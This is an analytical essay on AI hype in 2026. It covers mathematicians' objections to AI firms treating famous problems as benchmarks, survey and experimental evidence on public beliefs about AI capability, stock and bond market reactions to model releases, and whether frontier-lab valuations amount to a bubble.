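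The charge of marketing is weaker against people who have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Such people can still be wrong, as Hinton was about radiologists.

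A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos's hacking skill was excellent publicity, but tests by Britain's AI Security Institute largely supported it. A critic who repeats a claim backed by independent tests isn't engaging in criti-hype, because the claim isn't inflated. The accusation is fair when a critic repeats a frightening claim supported only by the company's word.

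### The Fields medallists' objection

Mathematicians had complained about hype before the Navier–Stokes result. In June 2026 the Leiden Declaration told policymakers "Don't believe the hype" and pointed to the industry's commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do, as The Next Web reported. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, by declaration co-author Harris (2026), described a worry that company publicity and uncritical reporting were distorting the purpose of mathematics.

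Three months later, the complaint had changed. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, reproduced by Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

The medallists argue that a famous problem is valuable mainly as a landmark. In the past, a solution reliably indicated new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A company that pursues solutions for their own sake can solve a famous problem without producing that understanding. It may also announce results too quickly to explain the methods or credit earlier work, and leave others to do both.

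More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Howlett points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao's signature was notable because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher writing for himself, argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that people can work out afterwards which machine-made proofs are worth understanding. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but thinks it is naive to expect companies to share that goal. He adds that universities can hardly criticize machines for producing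 so much mathematics after rewarding mathematicians for output for decades.

Doğan's point about incentives is strong, but it doesn't address the medallists' worry about who will do the explaining. Giving up the benchmark would also mean losing some of the best public evidence about models that nobody outside a company can use. Outsiders agreed on the difficulty of famous problems long ago and can check the answers, so these problems make good evidence as well as good advertisements.

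The companies have responded mainly to the complaint about unpaid work. Wallstreetcn reports that Dan Roberts, a research leader at OpenAI, acknowledged that rapid progress would be disruptive and said the company wanted more contact with mathematicians. OpenAI also withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after mathematicians there protested that they had to check and repair AI results without pay or credit.

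On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million, and the effort will include paying mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, a group founded that September, as responding, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Mathematicians may use the money to check and explain more proofs, but OpenAI had already refused to stop testing its private models on advanced problems.

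## What surveys and experiments show about public beliefs

Company publicity and press coverage don't reveal what people end up believing about AI. Polls can, but most of them measure whether people like AI rather than how capable they think it is or how fast they think it is improving.

One common survey question comes close to asking about the speed of AI progress. From 17 to 23 February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% answered too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. An Associated Press-NORC poll published in October found similar results, with 64% answering too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans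 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

These figures are weak evidence of how fast people think AI is improving. Someone who thinks progress is slow may still find it too fast for schools to cope, while someone who thinks it is explosive may welcome it. The questions also don't separate the pace of the technology from the pace at which it enters everyday life. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos between the two polls, yet the share of people worried about speed barely changed. However, the pollsters worded their questions differently, which could hide a small shift.

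### Whether people think AI is overhyped

Pew asked about hype more directly in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, found that, based on everything they had heard or read about AI, 21% of respondents thought people had made it a bigger deal than it really is, 36% thought people had made it a smaller deal, and 36% thought people had described it about right. Another 5% had heard nothing about AI.

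Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she had felt "a little saturated" by headlines about AI and was struck that so few people called it overhyped. She took this as a sign that people see something real in the technology.

That is plausible, but "a big deal" can mean dangerous as well as powerful. In the same survey, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high. Someone who thinks those risks get too little news coverage could answer "smaller deal" without believing that machines will soon match people. The survey took place more than a year before AI solved a Millennium problem, so opinion may have changed.

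Gallup and Bentley University ask a better question about ability in their survey, which is whether AI does particular tasks worse than people, about as well or better. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares the answers from 2023 and 2026. Americans still rated AI below people on every task that appeared in both years. The share who thought AI was worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. People who changed their minds mostly moved to "about as well". The share who thought AI was better rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

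These changes are small given how much AI improved over the three years, but the clearest gains were in software and mathematics, and a model can become a far better programmer without becoming a much better financial adviser. Driving is a fairer test of whether opinion lags behind the evidence. Morris (2026), in *VET*, notes that self-driving cars have better safety records than human drivers, although the figures come from Waymo, which operates self-driving cars.

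### How experts and the public differ

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, compiles several comparisons of experts with the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. The table shows some of their answers. Its last row comes from the LEAP forecasting panel.

| Question | Public | Experts |
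|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 (median forecast) | 10% | 18% |

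Most of these questions are about whether AI will do good. Experts may be more hopeful because they know more, but people who are hopeful about AI are also more likely to choose to work in the field.

The LEAP forecasts are better evidence about expected progress. On questions about capabilities, the public agreed with the experts in 9% of cases. When they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The public's forecast for the best FrontierMath score in 2030 was 25 percentage points below the experts'. Astra came close to a perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier in 2026, so the public was much too pessimistic. The experts' probability that AI would prove at least as important as electricity by 2040 was also 30 percentage points higher than the public's.

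The Millennium Prize Problems are an exception. The public gave AI a higher chance of solving one by 2030 than the experts did, and AI solved two in 2026. This was probably not foresight, since the same public expected AI to score lower on a mathematics test than the experts did. People who don't know how hard a Millennium problem is have less reason to give a low probability, which made their forecast more accurate in this case.

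In these comparisons, the public mostly expected less of AI than the experts did, and the experts' own forecasts of test scores were often too low. That makes it hard to argue that hype has given the typical American wildly inflated ideas of what AI will be able to do. Hype may still have raised public expectations that were once even lower.

Experts have mistaken beliefs about the public too. Yam told Wiblin that nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interacted with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of adults reported doing so. The true figure is probably higher, because people don't always notice the AI in a navigation app or a list of recommended films. By February 2026, the share of adults reporting this much interaction had risen to 36%.

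### Why "hyped" and "sceptical" are too coarse

Americans expect AI to progress more slowly than experts do, but they expect it to eliminate more jobs. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years in June 2026, up from 64% in 2024. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, 79% expected fewer jobs.

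Many people fear for jobs and also think AI does most tasks worse than a person. These beliefs are compatible, because an employer might prefer a worse machine if it is much cheaper, and AI could improve a great deal in ten years. Someone who holds both can't be classed simply as a believer in the hype or a sceptic.

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offers a more useful way to sort opinions about AI: by valence (whether someone thinks AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well they think it works) and trajectory (how fast they expect it to progress and spread). She uses these to describe four common outlooks in the American media. She uses "hype" to mean an optimistic outlook, whether or not the evidence supports a particular claim.

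| Outlook | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

People who expect AI to bring utopia and people who expect it to cause extinction agree about how powerful it is and how quickly it is improving, but disagree about whether that is good. The word "sceptic" covers both people who think chatbots are a con and people who use them every day but expect offices to take decades to reorganise around them. Evidence that current models work well should change the minds of the first group, but not necessarily the second.

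Morris's main example of Normalcy is a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. She objects that it underestimates the speed of technical progress, and cites Mythos as part of her evidence. But by November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor expected fast technical progress and slower social change. Trajectory should therefore also be split into technical progress, adoption and impact on society. Morris distinguishes these three, but her four outlooks combine them, and a person can easily expect technical progress to be fast but adoption and social impact to be slow.

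Her paper is a conceptual essay, so it can't show how many people hold each view. Existing polls cover only parts of the scheme. Gallup's comparison with people measures effectiveness, while the pollster Ipsos asks about impact. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in the spring of 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that 67% expected products using AI to profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years. That was up from 60% in 2022, although the list of countries had changed. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected such a change. Asking the same people all of these questions would show how many think AI is weak now but will soon be powerful.

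### Judging AI by old or free versions

In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued in a widely read essay that people underrate AI because they judge it by weak or free versions, often ones they tried long ago. If he is right, much of the disagreement about progress comes from people having different products in mind.

Pew's survey that month provides a partial test of Shumer's explanation. Gottfried and colleagues found that 51% of adults did not use chatbots. Some of them may have tried one in 2023 and given up, as Shumer's explanation would suggest. But six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and people with no interest may never have tried one. Their opinions are more likely to come from the news, friends and films than from a disappointing free version.

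Other answers fit Shumer's explanation better. When Pew asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% said chatbots, the most common answer, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and account for much of the recent progress. Only 6% of adults used Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT. Most people had therefore not used the models behind some of the year's most striking claims, and even paying customers see only what a company has released.

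None of this shows what people would think if they used better models. If experience with AI made people favourable to it, heavy users should be the least negative, and in one survey they were. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Among those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected its effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 54% of those who had not used it at all.

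Age groups in the same survey showed the opposite pattern. Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to have used AI in the past month, but they were also more negative about it, by 47% to 30%. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. People who dislike AI may also avoid it, which would make users look more favourable even if using it changed nobody's mind. All of these questions are about whether AI is good or bad, while Shumer's claim is about how capable people think it is, and a student who is impressed by a model can still dread its effect on the job market.

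Another possible explanation is that people ask chatbots easy questions. If a chatbot from 2023 could already suggest a recipe or tidy up an email, a model from 2026 will seem little better at those tasks, even on the most expensive subscription. Someone who only uses AI for such tasks could reasonably conclude that progress has stalled. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask which model people had used, when, and for what. They could then give a randomly chosen group the best available model for several weeks, set them demanding tasks, and compare their estimates of AI's abilities with those of a group that carried on as before.

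### Whether opinion follows the news

If hype drove opinion, opinion should change when hype increases. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. According to *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest figure comes from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

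The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 48% in February 2026. Models also improved rapidly during this period, but the overall balance of concern hardly moved after its earlier rise. Opinion did change within some groups. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), for example, a majority of adults under 30 (55%) were more concerned than excited for the first time.

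The jump between 2022 and 2023 followed the launch of ChatGPT. Publicity may have contributed, but in the same months millions of people tried the new product, prominent researchers issued public warnings, and there was a good deal of worry about jobs. A poll can't separate the effect of exaggerated claims from the effects of accurate ones or of people's own experience.

The Annenberg surveys come closer to following individual opinions, because the same 1,241 people answered in February–March and June–July 2026. Between the two surveys, Anthropic announced Mythos and then released Fable 5. The share of adults expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. People evidently changed their minds about local data centres within four months, while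 their general view of AI stayed much the same. Both surveys came before the mathematical results of the autumn.

### An experiment with 815 readers

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a common complaint about hype, that describing AI in human terms makes people overestimate it. To isolate the effect of such language, they chose at random what people read. They recruited American participants online between January and May 2026, and everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three articles. After the team removed those who had failed a reading test, 815 people remained.

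Four groups of 162 to 191 people read neutral explanations, seven or eight pages long, of either large language models or recommendation systems. For each technology, one version used human terms and the other presented the same content without them. For example, one text included the claim that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while its counterpart referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

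The team compared how far each group's answers moved:

effect of wording = (after − before, human terms) − (after − before, plain terms)

To take an invented example, if agreement with a statement rose from 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale among people who read the human terms, and from 3.0 to 3.2 among the others, the effect of the wording would be 0.1 points. Subtracting one rise from the other removes any change that comes merely from reading about AI or answering the questions twice.

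The 13 measures covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the remaining one, whether AI will equal human teachers. For language models alone, that measure gave weak evidence of an effect, but one such result among 13 could easily occur by chance. Hou and colleagues note that an earlier experiment likewise found that describing an AI system in human terms did not change people's trust in it.

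A fifth group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, one of which warned that its capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be with and without a real change in opinion. The results were about 37 times as probable with a change for safety testing, and about 147,000 times as probable for the effect on society. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure how much they changed.

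The warnings did not clearly alter beliefs about what AI can do. On a measure combining six questions about whether AI will match or replace human workers and whether people would want it to, the evidence favoured no change. The result on loss of human control was inconclusive, even though the articles were about catastrophic risks. In Morris's terms, reading alarming articles in one sitting changed valence more clearly than it changed beliefs about effectiveness.

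The finding about the danger articles is weaker than the finding about wording because Hou and colleagues compared these 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. Some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which could explain part of the change in those answers. The result on AI's overall effect is more convincing because that question stayed the same.

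Morris cites a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which found that stories of AI doom increased people's fear of existential risk without reducing their concern about AI's other harms.

The wording experiment is good evidence against the idea that a few human-sounding verbs immediately mislead readers. It is much weaker evidence about hype in general, because both versions of the language-model text described the models' "runaway success". To test hype, researchers would have to vary the claim itself, such as by telling one group that a company is close to AGI and another that its model has improved on last year's. They could then show a correction to some of the first group and see whether those readers' beliefs returned to where they started.

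Participants also read for less than an hour, whereas people outside the laboratory have heard about thinking machines for years. An effect too small to detect among 815 people after one session might add up with repetition. Years of hearing that AI "thinks" might equally have shaped participants' beliefs before the experiment, so that one more article using the word changed little.

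## How expectations of breakthroughs affect investment

Investors lose money when they are wrong about AI, so they have a stronger reason than most survey respondents to think hard about it. Their trades also leave a dated public record of when their expectations changed.

### From an expectation to a share price

A share is worth what investors think the company's future profits are worth today. They value distant profits less than near ones because they have to wait longer and may never get them. A possible breakthrough can therefore move a share price long before it happens, by an amount that depends on how likely investors think it is and how much they think it would change the company's profits.

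Suppose a security company's shares would be worth $100 if its products stay useful and $40 if AI makes most of them unnecessary. Investors who see a 10% chance of the bad outcome will pay 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = $94. If a leak about a new model raises that chance to 20%, the price drops to $88, a fall of 6.4%, even though most of these investors still expect the company to be fine. If they had already been sure the model was coming, the leak would not have moved the price.

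The whole market may have fallen on the same day, and an event study tries to remove that part of the change. Researchers use earlier trading days to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. They then calculate its abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here R is the share's return that day and Rₘ is the market's. β is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is the share's usual return when the market is flat. If the security company's share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero, it would ordinarily have fallen by 1.2% when the market fell by 1%. Its abnormal return is −6.4 + 1.2 = −5.2%. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days to capture slower reactions.

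The calculation doesn't remove the effect of other news about the same company or industry. If the security company also reported poor sales that day, the 5.2% includes the effect of that report. Measuring over a longer period captures more of a slow reaction, but also more unrelated news.

### DeepSeek and the price of Nvidia

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* calls it the biggest one-day loss in value for any US company. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell only 1.5%, so even if Nvidia usually moved twice as much as the market, the market's decline would leave about 14 percentage points of Nvidia's fall unexplained.

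Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, attributes the fall mainly to R1's cost. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science, but DeepSeek charged about 4% of the price of o1-preview. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. If good models needed so little computing, companies might buy far fewer chips than analysts had assumed.

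DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in December, a month before the crash. Taboga notes that prices moved only after data on R1's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. Investors seem to have reacted to the figure only once it was widely known.

Kimi K3, a second Chinese release that Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was also close to the best models of its day but not especially cheap. Taboga's figures cover 24–27 January 2025 and 15–17 July 2026.

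| | After DeepSeek R1 | Around Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI laboratory) | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI laboratory) | Not available | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount after R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies suffered. R1 was bad for Nvidia because it raised the possibility that AI might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 gave customers another strong model at an ordinary price, which hurt laboratories selling similar models.

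Taboga does not treat these falls as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also marking down chip makers, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. But the differences between companies are hard to explain without the two models.

Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the next day and reached a record high by late June 2025. Over the 18 months after R1, people used both open-weight and closed models much more, and demand for AI chips did not fall. Investors had correctly seen that AI was getting cheaper, but they were wrong, at least over that period, to expect this to reduce chip sales.

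### A sell-off with a fictional cause

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small firm, Citrini Research, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) describes it as a 7,000-word hypothetical report, dated June 2028, in which AI disrupts white-collar work and sets off a financial crisis. The next day the S&P 500 fell more than 1%. Shares in the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%, and IBM fell 13%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

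A scenario with no new facts can reasonably change a price if it describes a risk that investors had overlooked. But there was also plenty of real news. The US Supreme Court had ruled many of President Trump's tariffs illegal, and Fortune (2026) blamed the panic on his chaotic response as well as on Citrini. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) links IBM's fall to new features in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic was promoting the tool for modernising programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use on IBM's mainframes.

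Investors had also been nervous about AI before Citrini published anything. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as people sold shares in companies they expected AI to hurt, according to Fortune (2026). AppLovin, an advertising software company, lost almost a fifth of its value that day despite reporting higher profits than analysts expected.

An event study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) covers the three trading days from 23 to 25 February. Eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems, including IBM, lost an average of 6.4% compared with a group of large software and cloud companies. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies lost 2.6%. The study was meant to measure the effect of Anthropic's COBOL announcements, but it can't separate that from the effect of Citrini's post, because the period includes the Monday after the post.

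The banks' losses are a reason to doubt that COBOL explains everything. Cheaper modernisation should help banks stuck with old software, so something else probably pushed their shares down, perhaps Citrini's imagined financial crisis or the tariffs. The comparison may also understate the effect, because the comparison group included software companies that investors were selling for fear of AI.

### The Mythos leak

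Cybersecurity shares fell on Friday 27 March 2026, just after Fortune reported the leak about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's draft announcement described as far ahead of other models at hacking. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell by about 6%, Okta and Netskope by more than 7%, and Tenable by 9%, according to SmarterX's *Anthropic's Most Powerful Model Accidentally Leaked*. ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026), a summary of other outlets' coverage, puts the S&P 500's fall that day at about 1%, so general market weakness would explain only a small part of the drop.

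Analysts disagreed about whether the news was bad for these companies. ShareCompare (2026) reported that the bank Berenberg expected the model to bring incremental advances and pointed out that Claude could already look for weaknesses in code. According to Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, analysts at Stephens thought such a model might increase cyber threats rather than reduce the need for protection. If Stephens was right, the model could eventually raise the companies' sales.

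Mythos's performance in independent tests makes Berenberg's doubts about the model look weak, but it doesn't settle whether security companies will lose business. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that Zscaler's shares fell 11.4% and CrowdStrike's 7.5% on a later Thursday, even though leading security companies were by then working with Anthropic. Investors' worries had evidently outlasted the leak. CRN also mentions mixed analyst reports about Zscaler, so the later fall can't be attributed to Mythos alone.

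Staff at Anthropic, a private company, had been using Mythos for about a month when the leak occurred. Until then, people buying cybersecurity shares did not know about the model.

### What happens around many releases

People remember the model releases that moved prices a lot, so these are a poor guide to how a new model usually affects prices. Studies that include every major release avoid this problem.

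Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, examined 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in the use of AI on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 models. Over roughly a week from each release, the top fifth of companies did 1.7% better than the bottom fifth. The gap shrank to 0.9% after they allowed for other known influences on share prices, such as company size, and the statistical evidence for this smaller gap is fairly weak. Share prices responded less to 36 releases by smaller developers.

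Part of the gap opened before the releases, as it would if investors expected them or heard leaks. The top fifth also outperformed by 0.34% a week in weeks without a major release, compared with 0.60% a week over the whole sample. Investors seem to revise their views of AI gradually, and somewhat more around the release of important models. The data cover only about two years, and OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, much of it by developers.

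Bond prices might contain evidence about more dramatic expectations. If investors thought AI would soon make everyone vastly richer, or kill everyone, they would have less reason to save for the distant future, and long-term interest rates should rise. But an earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI releases, mostly of closed models.

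*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the analysis with 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. The model's capability made no meaningful difference. If bond investors were reacting to signs of an approaching transformation, the most capable models should have moved yields most. The result is hard to interpret because nobody knows why open and closed models would have opposite effects, and the release dates may coincide with other economic news.

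### The Riemann proof in two markets

Alpöge published the Riemann proof just after the stock market closed on Friday 20 November. Anthropic's shares hardly moved in after-hours trading, according to Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*. A normal event study isn't possible because the shares had been trading for only two days, too short a time to estimate their usual movements. The shares fell below their offer price within a week of the flotation, so the proof did not set off a lasting surge.

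Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, thinks investors were right. Alpöge and Claude could draw on Lean's library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, but medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who said that solving the hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to work for anything that people can test definitively, including improvements to AI itself. If he is right, the proof is important evidence about Anthropic's future, and investors underreacted to it. Marcus's argument is more convincing than Yudkowsky's about profits over the next few years, since most customers pay for work that no program can check so strictly. It is weaker for software and AI research, where tests are often available.

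Bettors on P versus NP reacted far more strongly. A prediction market contract pays a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if the event happens, so a price of five cents implies about a 5% chance.

The estimated probability of an answer to P versus NP before 2028 jumped from 5% to more than 50% in one week. At 5% the odds are 1 to 19, and at 50% they are even. To justify the jump, the week's news would have to be more than 19 times as likely if someone settles the problem by the deadline as if nobody does. The Riemann proof was strong evidence that AI can solve famous problems years earlier than expected. But P versus NP may be harder in a different way, because researchers have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle it.

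The market also implied a 16% chance of a verified answer in the remaining 37 days of 2026, which Mowshowitz thinks is too high. He thinks the odds for 2029 and later were too low, which would make the prices inconsistent. He learned of the market only when someone else posted about it, and a few eager traders can move the price of an obscure contract a lot.

The two reactions are compatible because a bettor on P versus NP needs only one correct proof to win, while a shareholder in Anthropic needs customers to keep paying more than its models cost to build and run for many years.

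### Paying for models that don't exist yet

Data centres take years to build, and their owners need years of income to recover the cost. A company that orders one today is therefore betting on what customers will pay for models it has not yet trained. If the models are excellent and it has ordered too little capacity, it has to turn customers away, but if it has ordered too much, it still has to pay for the capacity it doesn't need.

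Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, according to a Reuters report cited in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). For about 80% of that amount, or more than $400 billion, Anthropic either can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Its revenue in 2025 was less than $5 billion. The sociologists' account of promises turning into obligations applies literally here, because these obligations are contracts.

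Public investors are now helping to fund Anthropic. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose by 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price before recovering to about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune. At that price the company was worth roughly $2.2 trillion.

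OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly unchanged for two months, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). According to The Next Web, the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

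### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its future income can justify, often because they expect to sell it to someone else for even more. To test whether investors were overpaying for OpenAI and Anthropic, Peterson calculated how much revenue each company would need in ten years to justify its valuation, which was $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. He assumed that each company's revenue would grow steadily for those ten years and then by 2% a year.

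The answer depends heavily on the assumed discount rate and cash margin. The discount rate is the annual return investors require for waiting and taking risks. The cash margin is the share of revenue left after all costs, including new data centres and training.

| Discount rate and eventual cash margin | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
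| 15% and 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion |
| 10% and 25% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion |
| 10% and 40% | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion |

For comparison, Amazon and Walmart, the largest companies by revenue, each take in roughly $700 billion a year. In the most demanding case, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year for a decade and Anthropic's by 41%. About three-quarters of each company's value would come from cash it earns after the tenth year. Share prices have since risen, and in October OpenAI was reportedly negotiating a price that valued it at $1.43 trillion. At that price, and with Anthropic at $2 trillion, the two companies would together need between $1.4 trillion and $5.4 trillion a year in revenue.

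People who see a bubble can also point to the losses. Peterson cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it would take in between 2026 and 2030. Many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contract, while Anthropic's own payments are fixed. Some of the companies' investors also sell them computing power and may profit from those sales even if the shares disappoint, so their willingness to invest is weaker evidence that the shares are fairly priced.

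The best evidence on the other side is actual sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from just over $5 billion in August 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. If it then grew 41% a year, as in Peterson's most demanding case, it would reach about $93 billion after two years. Reuters reported that Anthropic forecasts $190–200 billion for 2028, about twice as much. A company's forecast before a share sale deserves some suspicion, but forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low so far.

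Customers also seem to want more computing than companies can supply. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone. Businesses that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026. But heavy use would not justify the prices investors pay if companies served it at a loss, so usage is weaker evidence than revenue.

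Strong demand makes it unlikely that the spending rests on hype alone, but it doesn't show that the shares are worth their price. AI could continue to improve quickly while competition lowers prices and customers keep most of the benefit. Taboga expects open-weight models to shift profits between companies but not eliminate those profits. Large companies with loyal customers and their own products would be safer than those that sell only a model. Peterson considers a more hopeful possibility for the laboratories, which is that they will earn royalties on discoveries such as new drugs or own stakes in the businesses that use them. The laboratories have published few financial details of such arrangements.

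The valuations alone cannot settle the question, because lowering the discount rate from 15% to 10% more than halves the revenue OpenAI needs to justify its valuation. Someone who calls current prices a bubble is mostly predicting thin margins or short-lived growth. That prediction could still be right if there are further breakthroughs, especially if rivals could copy them within months.

### False claims about using AI

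High prices for AI companies tempt other companies to pass themselves off as AI companies. "AI washing" means making false or exaggerated claims to investors or customers about using AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first settlements over AI washing, with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system that helped choose investments, but had no such system. Global Predictions had falsely claimed to be the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

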